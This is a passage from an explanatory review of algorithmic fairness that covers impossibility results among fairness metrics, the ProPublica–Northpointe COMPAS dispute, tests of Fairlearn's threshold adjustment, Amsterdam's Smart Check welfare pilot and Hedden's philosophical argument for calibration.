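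*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) adds the assumption that the higher a score is, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. Camp also assumes that a given score means the same risk in both groups and that higher scores mean higher risk. With any shared threshold that flags some people but not all, the group with the higher base rate then has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. For Groups A and B, either B's false negative rate is at least 2.5 times A's, or A's false positive rate is at least 1.6 times B's. Camp finds that COMPAS scores for Black and white defendants roughly fit these assumptions. His result is compatible with Bell and colleagues' result, since they did not require their lists to come from one score and one threshold.

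A tolerance can therefore remove the need to choose between metrics when base rates are close or prediction is good. Bell and colleagues want developers to set the tolerance beforehand, in consultation with stakeholders and subject-matter experts. Developers must also decide whether to measure gaps in percentage points or as ratios. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios because a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference when errors are rare.

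*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Camp reports that some fairness toolkits apply a similar range to error rates. The false positive rates in the table above are within five points of each other, but the lower is 74 per cent of the higher, so the system would pass a test that allows a five-point difference but fail one that requires a ratio of at least 80 per cent.

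### The accounting identity

Tolerances limit each gap separately. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* describes how the gaps add up. It assumes a score that is calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference between their outcome rates among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages that count most heavily where there are many people and both groups are well represented. For yes-or-no outcomes,

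imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

Groups A and B illustrate the identity if all flagged people get one score and all unflagged people get another, each equal to the share of those people, across both groups, who have the outcome. In the original system, which had equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the scores are 0.80 for flagged people and about 0.11 for unflagged people. When the developer raises Group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent to equalize the error rates, the scores become 0.68 and 0.12.

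| | Original system | After equalizing error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.118 | 0.150 |
| Imbalance | 0.016 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.039 | 0.050 |

The correction removes the imbalance but more than doubles the miscalibration, and the total unfairness rises because the system has become less accurate. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other. Better prediction reduces the total, which helps explain why Bell and colleagues found more workable combinations for better systems.

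The total can be near zero even when a system treats one group badly in one respect and the other group badly in another, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The weights also mean that a serious gap affecting a small minority adds little. The developer must still decide how to divide the total, but the identity implies that improving the predictor will make it smaller.

### Numerical outcomes

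Many systems predict an amount, such as a patient's medical costs, and the binary result does not always hold for them. Suppose borrowers repay anything from none to all of a loan, with every share equally common. The system has information only on whether each borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 25 per cent for everyone in the lower half and 75 per cent for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 90 per cent of the upper half and 10 per cent of the lower, and within each half the two groups repay alike.

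One group repays 70 per cent on average and the other 30 per cent, and the predictions are far from perfect. But they are calibrated within each group, because borrowers predicted to repay 25 or 75 per cent repay that share on average in both groups. They are also balanced, because any two borrowers who repay the same share get the same prediction.

In the general form of the accounting identity, the total depends on whether prediction errors vary with the outcome in the same way as group membership does. In this example the errors average zero within each half, so they do not vary in this way. A more accurate prediction of an amount therefore also need not reduce the total.

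The example is contrived, and the paper gives conditions under which the conflict returns. One is that a group's share of the population steadily rises or falls as the outcome increases. The other is that the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The loan example breaks the second condition because the prediction jumps by 50 points as repayment passes one half. Many real models smooth their predictions towards the average, which makes such jumps less likely.

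Turning the amount into a yes-or-no question can also bring the conflict back. If the bank asks whether borrowers will repay at least 80 per cent, the calibrated scores are 0.4 for the upper half and 0 for the lower. Among borrowers who fall short, the average score is about 0.34 in one group and 0.03 in the other. A developer who predicts amounts may therefore avoid having to choose between metrics, but only if the decision depends on the amount itself. The theory is less settled for outcomes with several categories. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that the standard proof that statistical parity conflicts with equalized odds covers only the binary case.

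### Base rates that respond to the system

Base rates can change when people know how a system will judge them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting their income truthfully. Complying has a cost that varies from person to person. The system sees a noisy signal of what each person did and approves or refuses them. If approval is worth r, a person complies when

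cost ≤ r × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the share of compliers approved and FPR the share of non-compliers approved. Suppose approval is worth €100 and the system approves 80 per cent of compliers and 20 per cent of non-compliers. Complying then raises the expected benefit by €60, so everyone whose cost is €60 or less will comply. The base rate is the share of such people in the group, and the institution can change it by changing r.

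Penn and Patty use this to satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity together. They first equalize the error rates, partly by randomising decisions, and then set the value of approval for each group so that the same share of both complies. The base rates are then equal, so the classic conflict no longer applies. They prove that this is always possible in their model without discouraging compliance in either group, as long as approval is allowed to be worth more to one group than to the other. Their three examples differ in how the costs are distributed.

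| Costs of complying | Compliance without incentives | Value of approval | Compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher throughout the second group | 50% and 16% | Higher for the second group | 50% in both |
| Higher on average in the second group, but more varied in the first | 50% and 16% | Equal | 84% in both |
| Lower on average in the second group, but more varied in the first | 50% and 84% | Equal, but negative | 16% in both |

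In the first example, treating the groups equally in the statistics requires unequal rewards for the same decision, but in the second it does not. In the third, the institution equalizes the groups by making approval a penalty, so fewer people in both groups comply, which is levelling down in behaviour rather than in error rates.

The model replaces the choice between metrics with a choice about whether the same decision may bring a larger benefit, or a smaller fine, to members of one group. Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income, but they do not say when it is justified. The institution also needs a good model of people's costs, which it may be unable to observe, and the old base rates and the conflict between metrics remain until behaviour changes. Penn and Patty exclude past crimes and medical diagnoses, which cannot respond to incentives. Honest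 mistakes on a welfare form might not respond much either.

Changing the base rates in a dataset is no substitute for changing behaviour. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates were equal. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

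### Limits on a single metric

Satisfying even one metric can make a system perform much worse when some people are harder to predict than others. Than compares a subgroup with everyone else on any non-negative loss, such as an error rate. Let m be the lowest average loss any decision rule can achieve in the subgroup, s the subgroup's share of the population, and R the loss for everyone else divided by the loss for the subgroup. The overall loss is then at least R × m if R is 1 or less, and at least R × m × (1 − s) if R is greater.

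Suppose a diagnostic system must misdiagnose at least 30 per cent of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of all patients, but can get the error rate for everyone else down to 5 per cent. Its lowest possible overall error rate is 10 per cent. Equalizing the error rates (R = 1) would raise the overall rate to at least 30 per cent, because the system would have to misdiagnose many more of the other patients.

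Than overstates the theorem by summarising it as "any decision rule is either bad or unfair". If the lowest possible error rate were 10 per cent for both groups, the most accurate rule would already be equally accurate for both. The trade-off arises when the lowest possible error rate differs between the groups.

Another theorem applies the same bound to a limited class of models. A simple model may do badly for a subgroup when a more flexible one would not. In that case, a developer can lower m by changing the model or collecting better features.

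Than also claims that learning from limited data creates disparity even when a perfect rule exists, but the proof shows only that, for any learning method, there is some problem on which the expected ratio of costs is at least 1/4. This bound allows a ratio of 1, which is perfect equality. The paper's further claim that strict fairness can require exponentially more data rests on a lower bound for the overall cost that holds for every learning method, including those that ignore fairness. Small groups are often harder to learn about, but these two bounds do not show that fairness causes the difficulty.

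A developer who has settled on one metric thus still has to decide how much overall error to accept for the sake of equality and which errors to equalize, since a missed diagnosis may matter much more than a false alarm.

### The Pokémon theorem

The Pokémon theorem is Smola and Smola's result that no finite list of tests comparing group averages can rule out every difference between two groups. For example, if everyone in one group is 40 years old, and half of the other group is 30 and half is 50, the groups have the same average age, but nobody in the first is over 45, compared with half of the second. Adding a test for the share of people over 45 would detect this difference, but the groups could still differ in a subtler way that the longer list misses. This remains true when the tests allow small differences. If each of m non-overlapping tests allows a difference of ε, some further test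 still fails whenever the total difference between the groups is larger than ε√m.

Longer lists of tests leave less room for hidden differences. In three datasets, Smola and Smola applied the tests that capture the most variation in the data and measured how much of the squared difference between the groups remained. The remainder fell to 10 per cent after 2 tests on COMPAS, 12 tests on one income dataset and 30 tests on another. But when they used the data to construct a single test for the two groups being compared, that test left little more than sampling noise.

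These differences come from the data, but Smola and Smola prove that removing all information about group membership before training does not resolve the conflict either. If base rates differ, features that satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds carry no information about the outcome. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) similarly finds that removing group information from features conflicts with equalized odds and with calibration when outcomes depend on the group.

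Partial removal is possible at a price, which Smola and Smola state as a limit:

Δp × predictive signal ≤ ε + ρ.

For yes-or-no decisions, the predictive signal is TPR − FPR within a group, ε is now the gap between the shares flagged, and ρ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. After the developer equalizes the error rates of Groups A and B, the signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the base-rate gap is 0.3. The two kinds of unfairness, ε and ρ, must therefore add up to at least 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Their sum is exactly 0.18, because the system flags 50 per cent of Group A and 32 per cent of Group B (ε = 0.18) and the error rates are equal (ρ = 0).

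If a regulator allowed a total of only 0.06, the signal could be at most 0.2. The developer could reach this limit by using the system for a random third of people and flagging nobody else, but she would flag only 27 per cent of those with the outcome. Approximate fairness is therefore possible, and the remaining choices are how much useful prediction to give up for it and which of the two gaps to reduce.

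### Whether judgment must take over

The Pokémon theorem shows that no finite list of tests can certify that two groups have identical distributions. Few people think fairness requires identical distributions, and a finite list can be enough for a narrower aim. If only the averages of ten characteristics matter, for instance, then ten tests cover them and every weighted sum of them. The theorem therefore does not establish that fairness must depend on the judgment of the people who build the system. That conclusion also needs the moral premise that the differences relevant to fairness are too varied for any finite list.

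It also needs the premise that experienced developers can notice which comparisons matter in the case at hand. A developer who inspects a system makes a finite number of comparisons, whether or not she writes them down, so the theorem applies to her list as much as to a printed one. If her judgment does better, it must be because of this ability. Defenders of practical wisdom claim roughly this, but whether and how reliably developers can do it is an empirical question.

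Explicit rules need not be a fixed list. An organisation could require engineers to search each new system for the largest remaining difference between groups and publish it. Such a search worked well in Smola and Smola's specially constructed test, but finding a difference does not establish whether it matters. If a search of Smart Check had found a gap between young parents and older single people, someone in Amsterdam would still have had to decide whether it was unjust.

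This much judgment is unavoidable, but the developer need not be the one to exercise it. A court, a regulator or a panel of welfare applicants could decide and record the reasons, which the next team could follow as a rule. The theorem concerns only the differences between distributions, so it cannot show that such rules must always fall short. A defender of the virtue-prior account would have to argue that from the nature of justice.

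## Tests of bias mitigation on data and in deployed systems

The proofs show which gaps between groups a developer cannot close at the same time. Someone has to collect and count outcomes to learn how wide those gaps are in a real court or welfare office, and whether a correction that works on old records still works on new people. The most famous study of this kind concerned COMPAS.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

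The American newsroom ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, for an investigation published in May 2016, and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The county had scored 18,610 people in 2013 and 2014, mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and the journalists kept the 11,757 assessed at that stage. They matched names and dates of birth to court records up to April 2016, and found wrong matches in 3.75 per cent of a random sample. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and missed court hearings.

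COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which sold the tool, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's user guide, both draw more interest from supervision agencies. ProPublica's comparison of error rates covered 7,214 defendants, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
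|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that made the dispute public, relied on false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to flag Black defendants as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants.

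Northpointe analysed the same data and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on the last row of the table, where a flag is about equally reliable for both groups. It argued that the gap in error rates was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. It added that these error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. A judge sees a defendant's score but doesn't know whether he will reoffend, so she can use the PPV but can't tell whether the false positive rate applies to him.

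ProPublica answered that this was the view of Northpointe's customers. A defendant who is not going to reoffend is concerned instead with how likely he is to be flagged anyway. ProPublica also pointed out that COMPAS had flagged more Black defendants than reoffended (59 per cent against 51 per cent) and fewer white defendants than reoffended (35 per cent against 39 per cent).

Each side was right about its own metric, since COMPAS came close to predictive parity but fell far short of equalized odds. Because the groups' base rates were so far apart, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both.

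Some of the supporting arguments were weaker. Northpointe complained that merging medium with high scores had inflated the false positive rates. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose from about two to about three. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. By ProPublica's own figures, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants. ProPublica had misread the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending. A higher score multiplied the odds by 2.2 for white defendants and 1.6 for Black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds.

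ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history who had the same outcome. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score. Northpointe called the model misspecified. The regression shows that those factors do not account for the gap, but other answers to the COMPAS survey's more than 130 questions might account for some of it.

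Neither side noticed an error in the data. ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. Barenstein (2019, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*) found that the journalists had excluded people scored after that date who did not reoffend but kept 998 who did. Without those 998 people, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45 to 36 per cent, and the PPVs fall to 55 per cent for Black defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants.

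The correction does not change the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates hardly change, because the 998 had much the same scores as other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the gap in PPV grows from four points to six and nearly half of all flags are wrong. By the time Barenstein wrote, this was perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and most researchers had accepted it as published.

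Better data made these percentages more accurate but did not settle whether a court should care more about the reliability of a flag or about the people wrongly flagged.

### How threshold adjustment works

A developer who wants to close a gap like the one in Broward County can keep the trained model and set a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. She first uses past cases with known outcomes to calculate the results of every possible threshold for each group. Suppose a new model gives these results for Group A, which has a base rate of 50 per cent, and Group B, which has a base rate of 20 per cent.

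| Threshold | Group A: true positive rate | Group A: false positive rate | Group B: true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% | 90% | 30% |

With a threshold of 40 for everyone, people without the outcome are twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. To reach equalized odds, the developer needs a pair of rates that both groups can attain. Group A attains 80 and 20 per cent at a threshold of 40. None of the listed thresholds gives Group B that pair, but an even mixture of its two lower ones does, because 80 is halfway between 70 and 90, and 20 is halfway between 10 and 30. The system therefore flags everyone in Group B who scores above 40, flags nobody who scores below 20, and gives each person in between a 50 per cent chance of being flagged.

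There are usually many pairs of error rates that the groups can share, so the developer also needs an objective, such as overall accuracy, to choose among them. Once deployed, the system looks up each person's group and applies that group's rule. To equalize only one error rate or the share of people flagged, the developer can normally use a single threshold for each group, without randomizing decisions.

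In this example, the adjustment correctly flags 20 more of the 200 people in Group B who have the outcome but wrongly flags 80 more of the 800 who do not, so accuracy for the group drops from 86 to 80 per cent.

Because of the coin toss, two members of Group B with the same score can get different decisions, and one person could get a different decision if the system ran again. Nithin Narla, an independent researcher, encountered this problem while testing ThresholdOptimizer, the version of the method in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. Identical runs produced different results until Narla fixed the sequence of random numbers.

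### Eight evaluations of one method

Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) tests ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations. These use seven data sources, since two evaluations share the same law school records. Most earlier studies had tested a correction on one dataset or on the same few datasets.

In each evaluation, Narla trained three standard models: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which combine many decision trees. Narla measured the gaps between groups on test records, set thresholds for statistical parity and measured the gaps again, then did the same for equalized odds. In three of the evaluations, Narla adjusted only the logistic regression and gradient boosting models. The first table gives the percentage-point gap in the share flagged between the most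 and least often flagged groups, before and after the adjustment for statistical parity.

| Evaluation | Groups | Records | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 6,172 | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| Folktables (income) | Race | 100,000 | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | Race | 18,692 | 32.9 → 1.1 | not tested | 35.1 → 3.0 |
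| FairGround (same law school records) | Race | 18,692 | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 |
| Lending Club (loan default) | Income | 100,000 | 1.8 → 1.9 | not tested | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Agricultural loans (default) | Type of business | 15,845 | 0.5 → 1.6 | not tested | 0.9 → 3.1 |
| MEPS (use of health care) | Race | 15,830 | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Student maths results | Sex | 395 | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |

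The second gives the gap in error rates, before and after the adjustment for equalized odds.

| Evaluation | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 70.1 → 65.4 | 68.6 → 73.1 | 100.0 → 65.9 |
| Folktables | 72.8 → 31.4 | 73.2 → 83.6 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law School | 54.3 → 6.0 | not tested | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| FairGround | 54.3 → 6.1 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
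| Lending Club | 3.8 → 4.7 | not tested | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Agricultural loans | 0.5 → 4.7 | not tested | 7.3 → 17.7 |
| MEPS | 3.4 → 3.0 | 5.3 → 7.1 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| Student maths results | 20.4 → 18.8 | 26.3 → 18.0 | 31.4 → 11.4 |

The adjustment helped most where the initial gaps were largest. For statistical parity, it narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that began above 20 points and widened 3 of the 4 that began below 5 points. The first figure counts the law school records twice, so 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 is a better count.

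The five failures among the large gaps were measurement problems. COMPAS's test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A comparison of the most and least flagged groups will often pick out groups this small, because one person's result can change their rate sharply, from 0 to 100 per cent in a group of one. When Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 test records, the adjustment had narrowed the gap for all three COMPAS models (from 38.5 to 18.7 points for logistic regression) and all three Folktables models.

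The fifth failure was the random forest for student results. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records work poorly on new ones. When Narla chose thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap shrank from 23.5 points to 0.7, and the random forest's failure on MEPS also disappeared. For the other two models, choosing thresholds this way gave smaller improvements than choosing them on the training records.

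With both checks, threshold adjustment reliably narrows a large gap. Setting small groups aside makes the figures more stable, but it doesn't show how the system treats the seven Asian defendants. Ferrara finds that the usual fixed limits raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes replacing them with statistical tests suited to each group's size. These tests give the smallest disparity that the available records could reveal, so an auditor can report when there are too few records to judge.

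Narla's COMPAS figures come from a sample of 6,172 defendants that ProPublica had prepared. Of these defendants, 45.5 per cent reoffended, which is close to the rate before Barenstein's correction, so the sample probably contains the same surplus of reoffenders.

Narla could calculate the loss of accuracy for five of the eight evaluations. On the FairGround version of the law school data, all three models cut the gap between groups in the share flagged by about 97 per cent, but gradient boosting lost 15.9 points of accuracy, logistic regression 14.8 and the random forest only 1.0. The loss was between 7.1 and 13.3 points on MEPS, and 3.5 or less on COMPAS and Folktables. Among the student models, gradient boosting lost 7.6 points of accuracy while reducing the gap by only about two.

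These losses reflect both a fairness constraint and a change of objective. The original models used the default threshold of 50 per cent, whereas ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the shares classified correctly among people with and without the outcome. When an outcome is rare, maximising balanced accuracy leads to many more flags even without a fairness constraint. Narla did not test the new objective without the constraint, so it is unknown how much of the lost accuracy the constraint caused.

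### Levelling down

If a test measures only the gap between two groups' error rates, a developer gets the same credit for harming one group as for helping the other. In Broward County, for example, she could equalize the false positive rates by no longer flagging 384 of the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged. She could also do it by wrongly flagging another 318 white defendants, which would help no one.

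The Lending Club evaluation used real loan records and had a similar result. Gradient boosting predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest, although the poorest actually defaulted only 1.4 times as often. The adjustment brought the ratio of predictions to 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4 per cent, although only 20 per cent of all borrowers defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would have turned away about ten times as many people as before. The switch to balanced accuracy, rather than the fairness constraint, may explain much of this increase.

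The agricultural loans also show that the ratio between two groups' flagging rates can move closer to parity while the differences between groups grow. Partnerships were flagged at 65 per cent of the rate for corporations before mitigation and 104 per cent after it. But the gap between the most and least flagged types of business tripled, because the model went from flagging about 2 per cent of each type to flagging between 16 and 19 per cent.

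In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute focus their criticism on levelling down, which means narrowing the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. They argue that most methods define fairness as a narrower gap, that levelling down is often the easiest way to achieve it, and that researchers seldom measure or justify the harm. They want developers to "level up" instead by setting a minimum rate that the system must reach for every group.

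If a screening system detects 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 of every 100 in another, equalizing the rates at 70% would mean 20 more missed cancers per 100 in the first group. A minimum rate of 85% would require 15 more detections per 100 cancers in the second group and no change in the first.

One reply is that levelling up also harms some people. Unless the predictor improves, the system can find those 15 cancers only with a lower threshold, which sends more healthy people in the second group for biopsies. Another is that many systems distribute a fixed number of things, such as university places. A place taken from one group then goes to someone in another, which is redistribution, not levelling down. A minimum rate is also itself a fairness metric, and someone has to decide that detection matters more than false alarms and that 85 per cent is enough. The critique is most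 persuasive where nothing is scarce and the loss plainly helps no one, as with the extra flags in Broward County. A developer can guard against such cases by reporting each group's rates along with the gap.

### Hiring data that looked equal

All these tests treat the recorded outcomes as the standard, and a correction can go wrong by altering that standard. For example, the hiring data that Sariola and colleagues resampled satisfied the usual metrics, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

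In an audit study, researchers send employers applications that match in qualifications but differ in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, so differences in qualifications cannot explain a gap in employers' responses. Ordinary hiring records lack this matching, and once a developer has resampled them, they no longer describe the actual applicants. Few organisations have audit data to check a corrected system against, so most must wait to see how it performs in use.

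### Smart Check in use

Amsterdam took unusual care over its welfare model, Smart Check, before waiting to see how it performed. The city spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It hired consultants, spoke to academics, chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, and asked a council of welfare recipients for its opinion. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said that it had never audited its model for bias.

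Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from the city's internal documents and from tests that city staff ran for the reporters. Officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform human caseworkers. They considered equalizing the share of flags that are wrong across groups, which is predictive parity stated in terms of errors. They decided that this measured the efficiency of the model's predictions but neglected its wider effect on vulnerable groups, so they chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags. This measure is also more practical, because investigators can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires them to know how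 many unflagged applications were in order.

In the first trial, which had no consequences for applicants, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The caseworkers whom the model was supposed to improve on had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and appeared less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

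The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. On the same applications, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal. But among flagged applicants, the share flagged by mistake differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch people than before. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

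Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole and says that reducing one bias will always increase another. That claim is stronger than the proofs support. They rule out perfect equality on several metrics at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Reweighting was unlikely to do this in Amsterdam because it added no new information about applicants.

At this stage, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, that its analysis had shown the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. One employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide, with training to keep them from trusting the model too much.

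In the summer of 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications for about three months, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

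The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low, since cases that deserved investigation were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have corrected this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. Perhaps the applicants had changed, or the reweighting had been fitted too closely to the first trial's applications. Chance may also have contributed, since three months of applications will contain few wrongful flags in some groups. The city could not compare the model's decisions with those caseworkers would have made in the same months, because the model had completely replaced their screening.

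The reporters' evidence also has limits. European privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so they relied on totals supplied by the city. When city staff repeated parts of their earlier analysis, they could not reproduce all of it exactly, though the overall findings were the same.

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because the model was biased and ineffective, and because political pressure was growing. Lighthouse Reports dates the announcement about the pilot to late November 2023 and the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024. The register lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023. The city last changed the register's text in September 2025, but it still includes equal treatment and better judgment among the model's advantages.

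Continuous monitoring could have caught the reversal sooner. Narla tested a simple alarm that adds up every excess over a permitted gap of 11 percentage points and goes off when the running total passes 10. A gap of 15 points adds 4 each time, so the third measurement sets off the alarm. Of 21 adjusted models, 9 set it off almost immediately because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 10 points. Another 5 set it off after Narla simulated a gradual return towards the original gap. The test used no real drift, and the simulated gaps could only move back towards their original values, so it did not reproduce a reversal like Amsterdam's. An alarm also comes too late for the people already flagged. Weerts told Cursor that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred.

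The people involved in Smart Check disagree about what went wrong. *Slimme Check* (2024), a notice about the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, says that the citizens' council provided valuable input, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the council sharply criticised the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had been proud of a system that he thought could make welfare more efficient and less biased, according to an article on the website of the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. A critic quoted in the same article saw "very fundamental" and unfixable problems in using the algorithm on real people. The pilot gave De Koning reason to doubt this model, but equal error rates would not have answered the critic's objection.

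## Moral arguments for each fairness metric

A gap between two groups is unfair only if some moral premise makes it unfair, and each fairness metric relies on a different premise. A developer who must give up one metric to keep another therefore has to compare their premises. Philosophers have mostly tested these premises with invented cases in which a metric conflicts with people's sense of fairness.

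### Calibration and equal evidence

Calibration within groups rests on the moral premise that a score should be equally good evidence about a person whatever her group. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them except perhaps calibration. He considers unfairness to individuals because of their group membership, such as marking someone down for being a woman. He sets aside unfairness to whole groups and unfairness unrelated to groups.

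In Hedden's thought experiment, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Someone uses each coin's label as its score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, relies on the one feature that matters, and has a better expected record than any other method. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

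| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Statistical parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions fail, even though the base rates are equal and nobody seems to have a complaint. The rates differ because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B contains borderline ones. Hedden reasons that fairness does not require a criterion that a perfectly fair method can violate. His conclusion also counts against Northpointe, which had defended COMPAS by pointing to nearly equal PPVs.

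One might object that a prediction about a coin cannot be unfair because it has no consequences. Hedden answers that this concedes his point, since the method is then fair. He adds that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them, and that someone could attach prizes to the predictions without making them unfair to the people in either room.

The comparison between rooms and real groups is more doubtful. Hedden grants that nobody has oppressed the people in room B and that the rooms have no effect on the coins, whereas race and gender affect both how people behave and which features an algorithm can use. He replies that one counterexample is enough to refute a necessary condition. This reply works against the view that fairness always requires equal error rates, but not against the view that it requires them only for groups that have suffered injustice.

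The example also doesn't support calibration, because calibration could not have failed in it. Each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads, so the scores are calibrated in any room. Hedden acknowledges that calibration is only the criterion the example doesn't rule out, and he argues for it separately. He says that if the same score indicated different probabilities in different groups, using it would seem to amount to treating individuals differently because of their group.

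He also considers a case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A land heads 10 per cent of the time and coins in room B 30 per cent. The only way to calibrate the scores within each room is then to score people by their room. Hedden is inclined to accept this awkward consequence and give up the idea that a fair algorithm must ignore group membership. Amsterdam had excluded nationality from Smart Check's features, so a city in its position might find that harder to accept.

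### One person in many groups

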